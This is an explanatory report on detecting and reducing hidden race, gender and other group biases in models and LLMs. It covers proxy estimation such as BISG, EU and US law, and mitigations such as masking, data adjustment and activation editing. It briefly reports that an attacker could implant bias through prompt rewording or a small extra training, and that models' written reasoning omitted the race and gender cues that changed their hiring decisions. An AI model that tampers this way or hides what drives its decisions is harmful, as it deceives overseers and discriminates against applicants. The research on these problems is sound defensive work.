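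The different cues led to far less similar conclusions about group differences. Weeber and colleagues examined 24 combinations of task and characteristic, such as medical advice and gender. They found significant differences between groups in one combination when the system prompt contained a name, in nine after real conversations, and in 20 when users stated their identity in a message. Another cue reproduced exactly the same differences in only two of the nine combinations found with real conversations.

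Stating race or gender directly may have such a large effect because people rarely mention either unless they want the answer to take it into account. The result for real conversations also needs caution because the researchers used only five conversations per group and did not match their topics, so one conversation about an unusual subject could look like a difference between groups.

### What a cue test measures

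A cue test measures how the model responds to a particular piece of text, including anything the text conveys besides the trait being tested. A name can suggest social class as well as race, a dialect changes the grammar of the request, and an earlier conversation adds a topic. If a model recommends a lower salary to someone writing in African American English, the designer has found an effect of that dialect on that question, not an overall measure of how the model treats Black users.

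To estimate the effect on a group, a designer also has to know how common each cue is among its members. Suppose a dialect lowers a model's approval rate by 10 percentage points, a distinctive name raises it by 3, and the two effects add up. If half of a group's members have such a name and 20 per cent write in the dialect, the group's approval rate falls by 0.5 points. If only 10 per cent write in the dialect, it rises by 0.5 points. Whether the same model favours the group can therefore depend on which of its members apply.

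This also limits what Arcuschin and colleagues can conclude about which groups the biases favour. In the six models other than Grok, all 22 gender biases favoured women and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. The pattern fits other studies of names, but they did not test African American English, which lowered ratings in every model Törnberg examined. The preferences for formal and flawless English could also hurt some of the groups that the names helped.

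Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that real users give and reporting each result separately. They also suggest checking what else a cue changes, such as reading level, before attributing its effect to race or gender. These steps don't show whether the model's response to a cue is justified, which requires comparing the response with what the cue actually predicts.

### Influences these tests miss

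A search can find only the influences that its designer or software selects for testing. The model that proposed concepts for Arcuschin and colleagues was given 30 applications per task, so it could easily have missed a dialect or religion that none of them indicated. Numerical audits have the same weakness. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tested a model trained on the Adult data by resetting sex, race and age to the values of the favoured groups. Correcting every decision that this changed still left women's selection rate at only 45 per cent of men's. Education and working hours, which the audit treated as legitimate qualifications, accounted for part of the remaining gap.

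Some characteristics are hard to edit realistically. Changing an applicant's apparent age on a résumé usually changes their experience too, and the quality check rejected every sampled pair for one age concept in the hiring task. That was reasonable, but it left the concept untested. The check passed other odd combinations, such as an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, where a model might respond to the unusual combination rather than the religion.

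Changing one detail at a time also misses effects that depend on a combination of details. A model could favour women in general but rate older women lower, or prefer men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs. Weeber and colleagues gave each user only one characteristic because testing every combination would have required too much computing. Arcuschin and colleagues used a single software engineering job in their hiring task, so they couldn't tell whether the preference for women extends to other occupations.

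Finally, a comparison between two versions of an application can't reveal the effect of anything they share. If every test résumé lists a US degree, the designer won't find out that the model marks down degrees from Nigeria. The comparison also won't show the effect of a prompt instruction to look for a "professional" candidate, because the instruction applies to both versions. To find such an influence, the designer has to vary the instruction or add applications unlike those already in the test.

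## How can a system be tested when nobody recorded the relevant group?

A cue test can't show whether a bank's Catholic applicants get fewer loans than its other applicants. That comparison requires knowing who is Catholic, and the bank may have left religion off the form to keep it out of its decisions. Leaving it off also removes the simplest way to check whether religion still affects those decisions.

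Companies and government agencies rarely hold data on individuals' race, as Elzayn, Black and colleagues point out in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2024). The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), doesn't collect this data, even though executive orders in force at the time directed agencies to look for racial disparities in their work.

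### Guessing the group from a surname and an address

The usual workaround in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to a racial or ethnic group. Census tables show how common each group is among people with a given surname, and how each group is spread across neighbourhoods. Bayes' rule combines the two:

*P*(group | surname, place) = *P*(group | surname) × *P*(place | group) / Σ [*P*(*g* | surname) × *P*(place | *g*)],

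where the sum runs over every group *g*.

Suppose that 40 per cent of people with a certain surname belong to group 1 and 60 per cent to group 0. One district is home to 0.3 per cent of the country's group 1 members and 0.1 per cent of its group 0 members. For a person with that surname in that district, the probability of belonging to group 1 is

(0.4 × 0.003) / (0.4 × 0.003 + 0.6 × 0.001) = 0.67.

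The surname alone gave 40 per cent, and the address raises it to 67 per cent.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. If the group 1 members with this surname are mostly recent immigrants who live in other cities, the estimate of 67 per cent is too high. A surname taken at marriage can also mislead. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, notes that the accuracy reported for such methods is often unreliable and differs between groups.

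Large organizations use BISG anyway. In a 2022 settlement with the US housing department, Meta agreed to build a system to measure and reduce racial disparities in advertising. The system uses a version of BISG to compare the racial makeup of the people who see an ad with that of the people eligible to see it. Researchers have also used BISG to study whether the IRS audits taxpayers of different races at different rates.

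### How a guessed group distorts the gap

In the earlier example of a city with two equal neighbourhoods, group 1 made up 80 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B. An auditor who knows only addresses would give each resident of A a probability of 0.8 of belonging to group 1, and each resident of B a probability of 0.2. Suppose a bank there rejects these shares of applicants:

| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Everyone |
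|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood A | 45% | 35% | 43% |
| Neighbourhood B | 40% | 30% | 32% |
| Whole city | 44% | 31% | 37.5% |

The true gap between the groups is 13 percentage points, but the auditor can see only the last column.

One way to estimate the gap is to count each resident of A as 0.8 of a group 1 member and 0.2 of a group 0 member, and the reverse in B. The estimated rejection rates are then 40.8 and 34.2 per cent, a gap of only 6.6 points. Another way is to plot the rejection rates against the probability that a resident belongs to group 1, fit a straight line, and extend it from 0 to 1. The rate rises by 11 points as the probability rises by 0.6, so this method gives a gap of 18.3 points.

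Elzayn and colleagues derive the error in each method. Let *y* be 1 for a rejection and 0 otherwise, *z* the person's true group, *p* the estimated probability and *D* the true gap. With a large sample,

weighted estimate = *D* − E[Cov(*y*, *z* | *p*)] / Var(*z*)

line estimate = *D* + E[Cov(*y*, *p* | *z*)] / Var(*p*).

The first covariance measures how much the group still matters among people with the same estimated probability. The group does matter in this city, because the bank rejects group 1 more often than group 0 within each neighbourhood, and the weighted estimate misses that difference. The second covariance measures how much the probability still matters within a group. The probability matters here too, because both groups do worse in neighbourhood A, and the line wrongly attributes that to group membership.

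If the two covariances have the same sign, the true gap lies between the two estimates, and the weighted estimate is the higher one when both covariances are negative. If they have opposite signs, both estimates err in the same direction and the true gap lies outside the range between them.

An auditor can check the signs with a small sample of people whose group is known. Meta worked with the polling company YouGov to ask some users about their race, and the researchers who studied tax audits matched some taxpayers to voter registration records. With such a sample, the auditor can report that the gap is between 6.6 and 18.3 points, after widening the range to allow for sampling error. In tests on voter and criminal justice data, this method gave ranges up to 5.5 times narrower than earlier methods. But it assumes the sample comes from the same population as everyone else, and people who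 volunteer their race in a survey may differ from people who don't.

The weighted estimate is exact if the model uses only the information that went into the guess. A bank that scored people by neighbourhood alone would treat everyone in A alike, so the first covariance would be zero. Real models use many other inputs, which may correlate with group membership within a neighbourhood.

### Stand-in groups and hidden clusters

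An older approach uses a different group, for which data exists, instead of estimating who belongs to the group of interest. In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) corrected models for such a group and hoped that this would also help the group of interest. They wanted one of their models to recommend small, medium and large local businesses in the right proportions. As a stand-in for size, they split businesses into three equal bands by the number of photos users had submitted, then adjusted the scores in each band.

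The average error across the true size groups fell from 9.28 to 6.63 percentage points. Adjusting by true size would have cut it to 0.31 points. The researchers knew how much error remained only because they had the true sizes. A company that had only photo counts could easily believe it had solved the problem.

A stand-in for the unrecorded group can help even if it has no obvious link to that group. On the Adult income data, adjusting a model by gender reduced its average error across racial groups from 3.73 to 2.23 points, almost as much as adjusting by race did (2.14). But Gupta and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen stand-in can make a model less accurate and less fair.

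A more recent paper, *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026), tries to infer the missing group from the inputs. It assumes that some inputs have a different distribution in each hidden group. The algorithm starts with a rough guess at each person's probability of belonging to each group. It calculates a typical profile for each group from those probabilities, updates the probabilities using the profiles, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. It then subtracts from every input the part that the estimated groups predict. Lin and Booth report that this can substantially reduce disparities with a modest loss of accuracy.

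The method needs no labelled sample, but this is also its main weakness as a test, because nothing confirms which groups it has found. In employment data, the clusters might be men and women, or equally full-time and part-time workers. For yes-or-no outcomes, Lin and Booth also choose between possible groupings partly by how similar the groups' average outcomes are. That may suit someone building a model, but an auditor who picked the grouping with the smallest difference in outcomes would tend to miss the disparity they were looking for.

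### How strong would an unrecorded variable have to be?

An auditor who can't estimate the group can still ask how strong its influence would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Suppose the hospital in the earlier quarry example finds that patients from the quarry district are twice as likely to become seriously ill as similar patients from elsewhere, and concludes that living near the dust is dangerous. A critic replies that ethnicity, which the hospital never recorded, could explain the whole difference, because minority patients receive worse care wherever they live.

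Let *a* be how many times as common minority patients are in the district as elsewhere, and *b* how many times worse care multiplies their risk. The largest risk ratio that ethnicity could produce without any effect from the district is

*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1).

If minority patients make up 80 per cent of patients from the district and 16 per cent of those from elsewhere, *a* is 5. If worse care doubles the risk, *b* is 2 and the formula gives 10/6, or about 1.7, so ethnicity can't account for the whole doubling. It could do so only if worse care multiplied the risk by at least 2.7.

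Researchers can use the census to estimate *a* without hospital records of ethnicity, provided the hospital's patients resemble the residents. If neither number is known, they often report the value that both would need to reach, which epidemiologists call the E-value. Here it is 3.4. The hospital can compare this with factors it did record. If smoking is 1.5 times as common in the district and doubles the risk, the missing variable would need to have a much stronger influence than smoking.

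The calculation can't show whether such a variable exists. It also doesn't account for chance or for errors in the diagnosis, so a result with a high E-value could still be due to faulty labels.

### What does a recorded group record?

Even in a labelled sample, a person's group can depend on who assigned the label. A woman might describe herself as mixed-race in a survey and appear as Black in police records, while BISG gives her a high probability of being Hispanic because she took her husband's surname. An auditor could place her in three different groups even if no record contained a clerical error.

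In the best-known audit of a criminal justice algorithm, journalists at ProPublica compared the errors that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, made for Black and white defendants. COMPAS did not use race as an input, so the journalists took each person's race from the records of the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2018) object that researchers argued at length about bias in the algorithm but largely ignored how the sheriff's office had assigned the racial labels.

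Official categories also change. The US census counted people as "mulatto" in 1870 and 1880, added "quadroon" in 1890, dropped both in 1900, brought back "mulatto" in 1910 and 1920, and removed it for good in 1930. In 1923 the Supreme Court denied citizenship to an Indian man, ruling that he was Caucasian but not white. A group can therefore appear to grow or shrink in data from different decades when only its definition has changed.

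The right label depends on the question. If an auditor suspects that recruiters react to applicants' faces, how other people classify the applicants matters more than how the applicants describe themselves. Self-description seems better for finding out whether a health service reaches people who identify with a community. BISG is imperfect for both purposes because it is based on what is typical of people with the same surname and neighbourhood.

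Benthall also sees a dilemma in using racial categories. A designer who ignores them stops measuring inequality, but using them reinforces a classification that was unequal from the start. The article proposes that software should look for patterns of segregation in housing or social networks and treat the segregated groups as the ones to protect. This avoids official labels. However, the article only sketches the technique, and an auditor would still have to explain to a court or the public who those groups are.

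### Sensitive data in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations, with strict exceptions, from processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or health. The ban does not cover gender or age, so a European company can usually audit a system for gender or age bias more easily than for racial bias.

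Guessing a person's ethnicity doesn't avoid the prohibition. Papageorgiou argues that a guess counts as sensitive data even if it is wrong. The surname or postcode used to make the guess can count too, because the EU's Court of Justice interprets the prohibition to cover data that reveal such information indirectly. Some legal scholars would exclude data that allow only an unreliable guess, but the court has set no accuracy threshold.

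The EU's AI Act contains an exception for using sensitive data to find and correct bias. It originally applied to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and a new Article 4a now governs the exception. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*, providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" process sensitive data to the extent "strictly necessary" for this purpose. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and meet several further conditions.

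The political agreement behind the amendment also extended the exception to systems that are not high-risk, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July but postponed many of the duties on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Many developers are therefore allowed to test for bias with sensitive data before the Act requires them to look for it.

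Separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still going through the EU's legislative process on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Disparate impact in the United States

US law has long allowed some claims over a practice that treats everyone alike but disadvantages one group, which lawyers call disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognized such claims in employment in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. A case has three steps:

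1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The first step usually requires data on applicants' groups.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds that December, and the CFPB changed its lending rules in April 2026. *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the department dropped its rule in July. The Federal Trade Commission pared back its use of disparate impact in August, according to *FTC pares back disparate impact* (Appel, 2026). *HHS’s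 Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (KFF, 2026) describes a similar rule at the health department.

The most far-reaching document on employment is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June. It calls the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to an employer's likely intent. Under its reading, an employer would need only a rational business purpose to justify a practice at the second step. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the unequal results and give specific evidence of a better alternative.

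The opinion argues that the threat of liability pushes employers into race-based decisions. Its main example is New Haven, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself unlawful discrimination. The opinion adds that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer that finds a racial gap and retrains its model to narrow it could be breaking the law.

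The opinion doesn't change Title VII or end claims by private individuals or claims under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. An employer could therefore face a private lawsuit for ignoring a gap and a federal complaint for correcting it. Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

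The EEOC has also asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In December 2026 it voted to stop requiring tens of thousands of companies to report their workforce demographics (Associated Press, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*, 2026). Those reports covered employees, so they could not show whom a screening model had rejected, but they gave outsiders a reason to ask about it.

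### The Workday case

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software to employers, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him, according to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026).

In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims included disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. At a hearing, the judge called this argument "odd" for a company based in California and said it would expose Workday to the laws of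 every other state and country (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

The ruling lets the claims proceed but does not decide whether the software discriminated. A racial gap could be hard to prove if most of Workday's records, like those of pymetrics, don't include the applicant's race.

### Should organizations collect the data?

One reason to collect sensitive data is that the alternatives measure gaps between groups less accurately, as in the two-neighbourhood city. Asking people also lets them describe themselves or decline to answer, whereas they may never learn which group an algorithm inferred from their surname.

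Collecting sensitive data for an audit creates a privacy risk, because the data can leak or a later manager can use them for something else. A record of religion or ethnicity is especially dangerous if a hostile government obtains it. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities accepted the goal of correcting bias but asked lawmakers to keep the exception strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to National Law Review.

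Facebook's history gives both sides some support, because group labels made discrimination easier, as privacy advocates fear, but declining to collect race did not prevent it. Instead of asking users for their race, the company inferred an "ethnic affinity" from the pages they visited and let advertisers use it. ProPublica found that advertisers could exclude Black, Hispanic and Asian users from housing advertisements.

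One compromise is to collect labels from a small sample and keep them away from the people who run the model. In Meta's arrangement with YouGov, users gave their race outside Facebook. The companies planned to combine the answers with Meta's data using cryptographic tools that let two parties calculate a result without seeing each other's records. This reduces the risk of misuse, but it works poorly for small groups. If 1 per cent of users follow a certain religion, a random sample of 2,000 will include about 20 of them, too few to detect any but a very large gap.

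## What reduces a hidden influence once it has been found?

Group labels can help repair a model as well as audit it. A designer who has data on the excluded variable during training can stop other inputs from acting as proxies for it.

### Training with the variable, then masking it

To avoid omitted-variable bias, Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, propose removing the variable after training instead of before it. Their method, train-then-mask, has three steps:

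1. Train the model on all the inputs, including the sensitive variable.
2. When the model makes predictions, give everyone the same value of that variable, for example by treating every applicant as a woman.
3. Add the same constant to every score, using whichever constant makes the decisions most accurate on a separate set of data.

In the earlier example of a city with two neighbourhoods, past decisions took 10 points off every member of group 1. A model trained on both group and neighbourhood attributes the whole penalty to group and gives neighbourhood no weight. Setting everyone's group to the same value after training therefore removes the gap, whereas deleting group before training leaves a gap of 3.6 points.

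Real groups also differ in their other inputs, so masking narrows the gap between them but doesn't close it. The table shows how much the rate of positive classifications differs between groups for a linear model.

| Data | Sensitive variable | Gap with the variable | Gap after deleting it | Gap after masking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Gender | 17.0 points | 16.3 points | 9.2 points |
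| German credit | Age | 26 points | 23 points | 19 points |
| COMPAS reoffending | Race | 35 points | 22 points | 20 points |

Masking lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point compared with the unrestricted model. An older method changes some training labels to equalize the groups' success rates. It cut the income gap further, to 5.3 points, but reduced accuracy from 82.5 to 80.7 per cent.

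Ghili and colleagues argue that equal rates can be the wrong target. In their example, a college admits three of four applicants from group A and two of four from group B, but it rejects an applicant from A and admits one from B with an identical record. Group A does better overall only because its applicants have higher test scores. Equalizing the rates would hurt group A, which already faces discrimination, while masking would remove the penalty.

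The method's guarantee holds only if the model would rank people in the same order whichever group value it used for all of them. This condition fails if, for example, a symptom predicts disease in women but not in men. Neural networks often break it too. In one fitted to the German credit data, masking changed the order of 26 per cent of pairs of people in the same group, while deletion changed 33 per cent.

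Masking has a legal advantage because the finished model doesn't need an applicant's group as an input. But the designer needs that information for training, and a US lender that isn't allowed to ask customers about race won't have it.

### Adjusting the data

Masking leaves the correlations between group and ordinary inputs in place. Aliverti, Lum and colleagues (2018), in *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling*, remove them from the data before training. In its simplest form, their method replaces each input *x* with

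*x* − (average of *x* in the person's group).

Every group then has the same average on every input, so a linear model's scores also have the same average in every group. The full method also compresses the inputs into fewer combinations, which makes it practical for data with thousands of columns. A flexible model may still detect the group from patterns that averages don't capture, so the researchers add combinations of inputs as extra columns before adjusting the data.

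They tested the method on the COMPAS records of more than 6,000 defendants in Florida, predicting who would be arrested again within two years. The adjustment substantially narrowed the gap between racial groups' predicted risks. It lowered accuracy from 66.9 to 65.4 per cent for logistic regression, but from 67.1 to 60.6 per cent for a random forest, a more flexible model.

The legal cost may be higher. Suppose that a linear model multiplies the adjusted inputs by weights *w* and accepts scores above *t*. An applicant passes if

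*w* · (*x* − group average) > *t*,

which is the same as

*w* · *x* > *t* + *w* · (group average).

Each group therefore has its own cutoff. A 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even as affirmative action, as Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) explain in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*. They add that European law leaves more room to correct indirect discrimination. But the employer would also need to know each applicant's group when making the decision, and European law restricts the use of ethnicity data.

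### Equal outcomes from a model that detects the group

A designer can avoid explicit group cutoffs by penalizing unequal outcomes during training. The penalty used by Lohaus and colleagues is

λ × (average score in group 1 − average score in group 0)²,

where a larger λ pushes the model harder towards equal outcomes. The trained model receives only the ordinary input, in this case a photograph of a face, so it appears to be blind to group membership.

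The researchers trained image networks to recognize traits such as smiling, with a penalty for unequal results across a protected trait such as gender. They tested 72 pairs of traits, each at 12 penalty strengths. They also trained a probe to predict the protected trait from each network's features. As the penalty increased, the probe tended to become more accurate in 71 of the 72 pairs, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. In networks trained to judge whether people were attractive, a stronger penalty raised the accuracy of gender prediction by more than 8 points, to 98 per cent.

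High recoverability doesn't prove reliance, so the researchers also tried to reproduce the networks' decisions with an openly group-aware model:

*F*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *a*₁*g*(*x*) + *a*₂.

Here *f* scores the trait of interest, *g* predicts the person's gender, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are constants. For attractiveness, this model matched the penalized network's decisions about as well as a second network trained from a different random start. Replacing each person's value of *g* with a typical value for the other gender changed up to 30 per cent of the decisions, while retraining changed about 7 per cent.

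A model that never receives a protected attribute can therefore still behave as though it applied a different cutoff to each group. Lohaus and colleagues argue that this is likely to be unlawful in many US settings, though the courts may disagree. The experiment doesn't cover every method, and in the test on smiling, the changes were too small to distinguish from the effects of retraining.

A language model can also produce equal outcomes while retaining a usable signal of race internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a typically Black or White name. Approval rates were equal, but the average difference in activations between the paired applications grew through nearly all of the model's layers. When the researchers added that difference back at sensitive layers, they could reverse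 almost all decisions in one direction but few in the other. This asymmetry was reversed in Qwen2.5.

The researchers multiplied the difference by between 5 and 40 before adding it, which is a far larger change than a different name produces. The result is therefore better evidence that someone could tamper with the model than that ordinary applicants face discrimination. They also showed that an attacker could introduce bias by rewording the prompt or by training fewer than 6,000 extra parameters.

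### Telling a model to ignore race and gender

The easiest remedy to apply to a language model is an instruction not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions, from a short reminder about the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. The models read real IT résumés, with names changed to signal race and gender, and decided whether to interview each candidate.

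The instructions seemed to work in a simple version of the task, where gaps in interview rates between Black and White candidates were below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models. The researchers then added an employer's name and location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

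Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. For this test, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Across models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Meta's page included phrases about welcoming different voices, but deleting them made little difference. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed.

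Removing names did not solve the problem either. The researchers added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés, using Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, to signal Black candidates and Georgetown and Emory to signal White ones. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, although a college can also suggest prestige or a region.

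Instructions that narrow the average gap can also distort individual decisions. Christian and Mazor (2026) compared models' answers about a person with their answers when the prompt left out race and gender, in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They measured the distance in log-odds, where each point is a factor of about 2.7 in the odds of a "yes". GPT-4.1's answers were 3.85 points from its blind answers on average. Telling it to ignore race and gender increased the distance to 4.64, and telling it to answer as if it didn't know them increased it to 9.24. Reminders may not help people either, since there is only weak evidence that taking a bias-awareness test improves their hiring choices.

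### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks had more success with affine concept editing, which changes a model's activations while the model reads and answers. They used a separate set of invented scenarios, with Black-associated and White-associated versions, to find the part of the activations that carries information about race. They repeated the four-step procedure for gender and for every layer.

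First, average the activations for each version. Call the two averages *r*₊ and *r*₋.

Second, find the direction that separates them. Some of the numbers in an activation vary much more than others, so the researchers divide each difference by that number's standard deviation σ, a step they call whitening:

*d* = (*r*₊ − *r*₋) / (σ + 0.0001).

Dividing *d* by its own length gives a direction *u* of length 1.

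Third, find the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

*b* = ½(*r*₊ · *u* + *r*₋ · *u*).

Fourth, move every new activation *v* to the midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

Suppose the group averages along *u* are 6 and 2, so the midpoint is 4. The edit lowers a value of 7 by 3 and raises a value of 1 by 3, so both become 4. The parts of each activation at right angles to *u* stay the same.

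At its basic setting, the earlier intervention against implicit personalization would instead set both values to zero. In this example, zero is well outside the range between the two averages, so later layers might receive activations unlike any that occurred in training. Setting the values to zero worked in early tests on two models but left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

Affine editing reduced gaps in interview rates to under 1 percentage point in most tests and under 2.5 in all of them. It also worked on the college résumés, although the researchers had found the race direction using different text. This is their best evidence that the models were responding to race and not just to a college's prestige.

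Reducing the bias lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

The tests covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. Editing requires access to a model's activations, so an employer that uses a closed commercial model can't do it without the developer's help.

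### Do such edits work on newer models?

The bias that needs correcting may change from one model to the next. Gao and colleagues found no racial gap in OpenAI's 2026 model, although its 2023 model had favoured White candidates.

Different groups may need separate corrections. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained further to act as assistants selected women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8 per cent more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than non-disabled ones. Comparing ten models before and after this training showed that it enlarged all three effects. It also made the models far more responsive to qualifications, so returning to the earlier versions would not help an employer. Correcting only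 for race and gender would leave the disability penalty largely in place.

Several 2026 studies tested related edits, known as activation steering, with mixed results. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that steering reduced dialect bias more than instructions did in all six models. Steering lowered one measure of the preference for standard English by 7 to 21 per cent, so most of that preference remained. Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests changed by at most 2.5 points.

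In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), an edit learned on one task usually reduced racial bias on another. However, the edits that reduced bias the most also reduced accuracy the most, and one, applied at high strength, increased bias on the task it was learned on. An edit can still be fairly selective. In *GGSS* (2026), which tested models that accept images, steering against racial bias lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy at recognizing gender only from 97.5 to 96.3 per cent.

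These studies support the general approach, but none repeats the hiring test with company details and a selectivity rule. A designer would need to rerun that test on each new model.

Edits along a single direction can also leave information behind. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) shows that a flexible classifier can still recover gender after existing erasure methods, and that more thorough erasure tends to make the features less useful. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) presents a method with a better trade-off between erasure and usefulness, and with theoretical guarantees under stated conditions. In a hiring model, the remaining information matters only if the model relies on it, which can be tested with counterfactual pairs.

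### Removing the cue from the question

Designers who can't edit a model's activations can change its prompt instead. Christian and Mazor let models send a redacted question to a fresh copy of themselves, which had never seen the person's race or gender. GPT-4.1 did this in 24 to 35 per cent of cases when told to ignore those details or imagine not knowing them. It never stated the person's race or gender outright, but 18 to 33 per cent of its requests contained gendered pronouns.

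Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, make the redaction automatic. Their method, identity-robust generation, has three stages:

1. Software finds statements about the user's identity, and a language model judges whether removing each one would change the information needed for the answer.
2. A model rewrites the question without the irrelevant statements, and the main model answers it.
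3. If personalization is wanted, a model adjusts only the style of the answer. A check compares the two versions, and the user gets the neutral one if the meaning has changed.

The researchers added 18 identities, such as "Muslim", "unemployed" and "senior citizen", to questions from four tests. They measured bias as the average distance between each identity's score and the mean score for all 18. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B without the third stage.

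| Test | Bias before | Bias after | Score with no identity stated | Score with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.89 | 0.15 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| Difficult general knowledge | 0.35 | 0.17 | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.40 | 0.11 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.38 | 0.18 | 99.0 | 99.1 |

Across three models, the rewriting method reduced bias by an average of 77 per cent compared with ordinary prompting and 45 per cent compared with an instruction to disregard identity. The percentages are large partly because the original differences were small, usually less than 1 point. Bias fell most in absolute terms for gpt-oss-20B on general knowledge, from 4.48 to 0.25 points. Scores stayed close to those for questions with no identity, so the method did little harm to performance.

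In a test of the third stage, the method changed the reading level of answers for users with a high-school education or a PhD while keeping bias low. But it removes only explicit statements, so it would not protect someone who writes in African American English without mentioning race.

### When the removed variable matters

All these methods can remove information that a person needs. Train-then-mask is unsuitable when the sensitive variable itself should affect the answer. For example, if a disease is more common in women, treating every patient as a man will understate women's risk. The method does keep other relevant inputs, such as a patient's work in a quarry.

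Adjusting data to remove group differences can distort the inputs. Suppose that 40 per cent of minority patients and 10 per cent of majority patients work in a dusty quarry. If quarry work is coded as 1 and other work as 0, subtracting each group's average leaves minority quarry workers with a value of 0.6 and majority quarry workers with 0.9. A model would then treat the minority workers as less exposed, although they breathe the same dust.

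Aliverti and colleagues acknowledge that predictions independent of race may underestimate some people's chance of re-arrest. They argue that nobody knows how much of the racial difference in arrests comes from policing, and that a society might want equal predictions anyway to avoid widening disparities in imprisonment. That defence is weaker in medicine, where underestimating a patient's risk can keep them from getting treatment.

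Affine concept editing raises the same problem inside a language model. Karvonen and Marks intended it for decisions in which race and gender should not count, and did not try to erase everything a model knows about either. A hospital, for example, would have to switch the edit off for questions about pregnancy. A small drop in an average MMLU score doesn't rule out a larger drop in accuracy on such questions.

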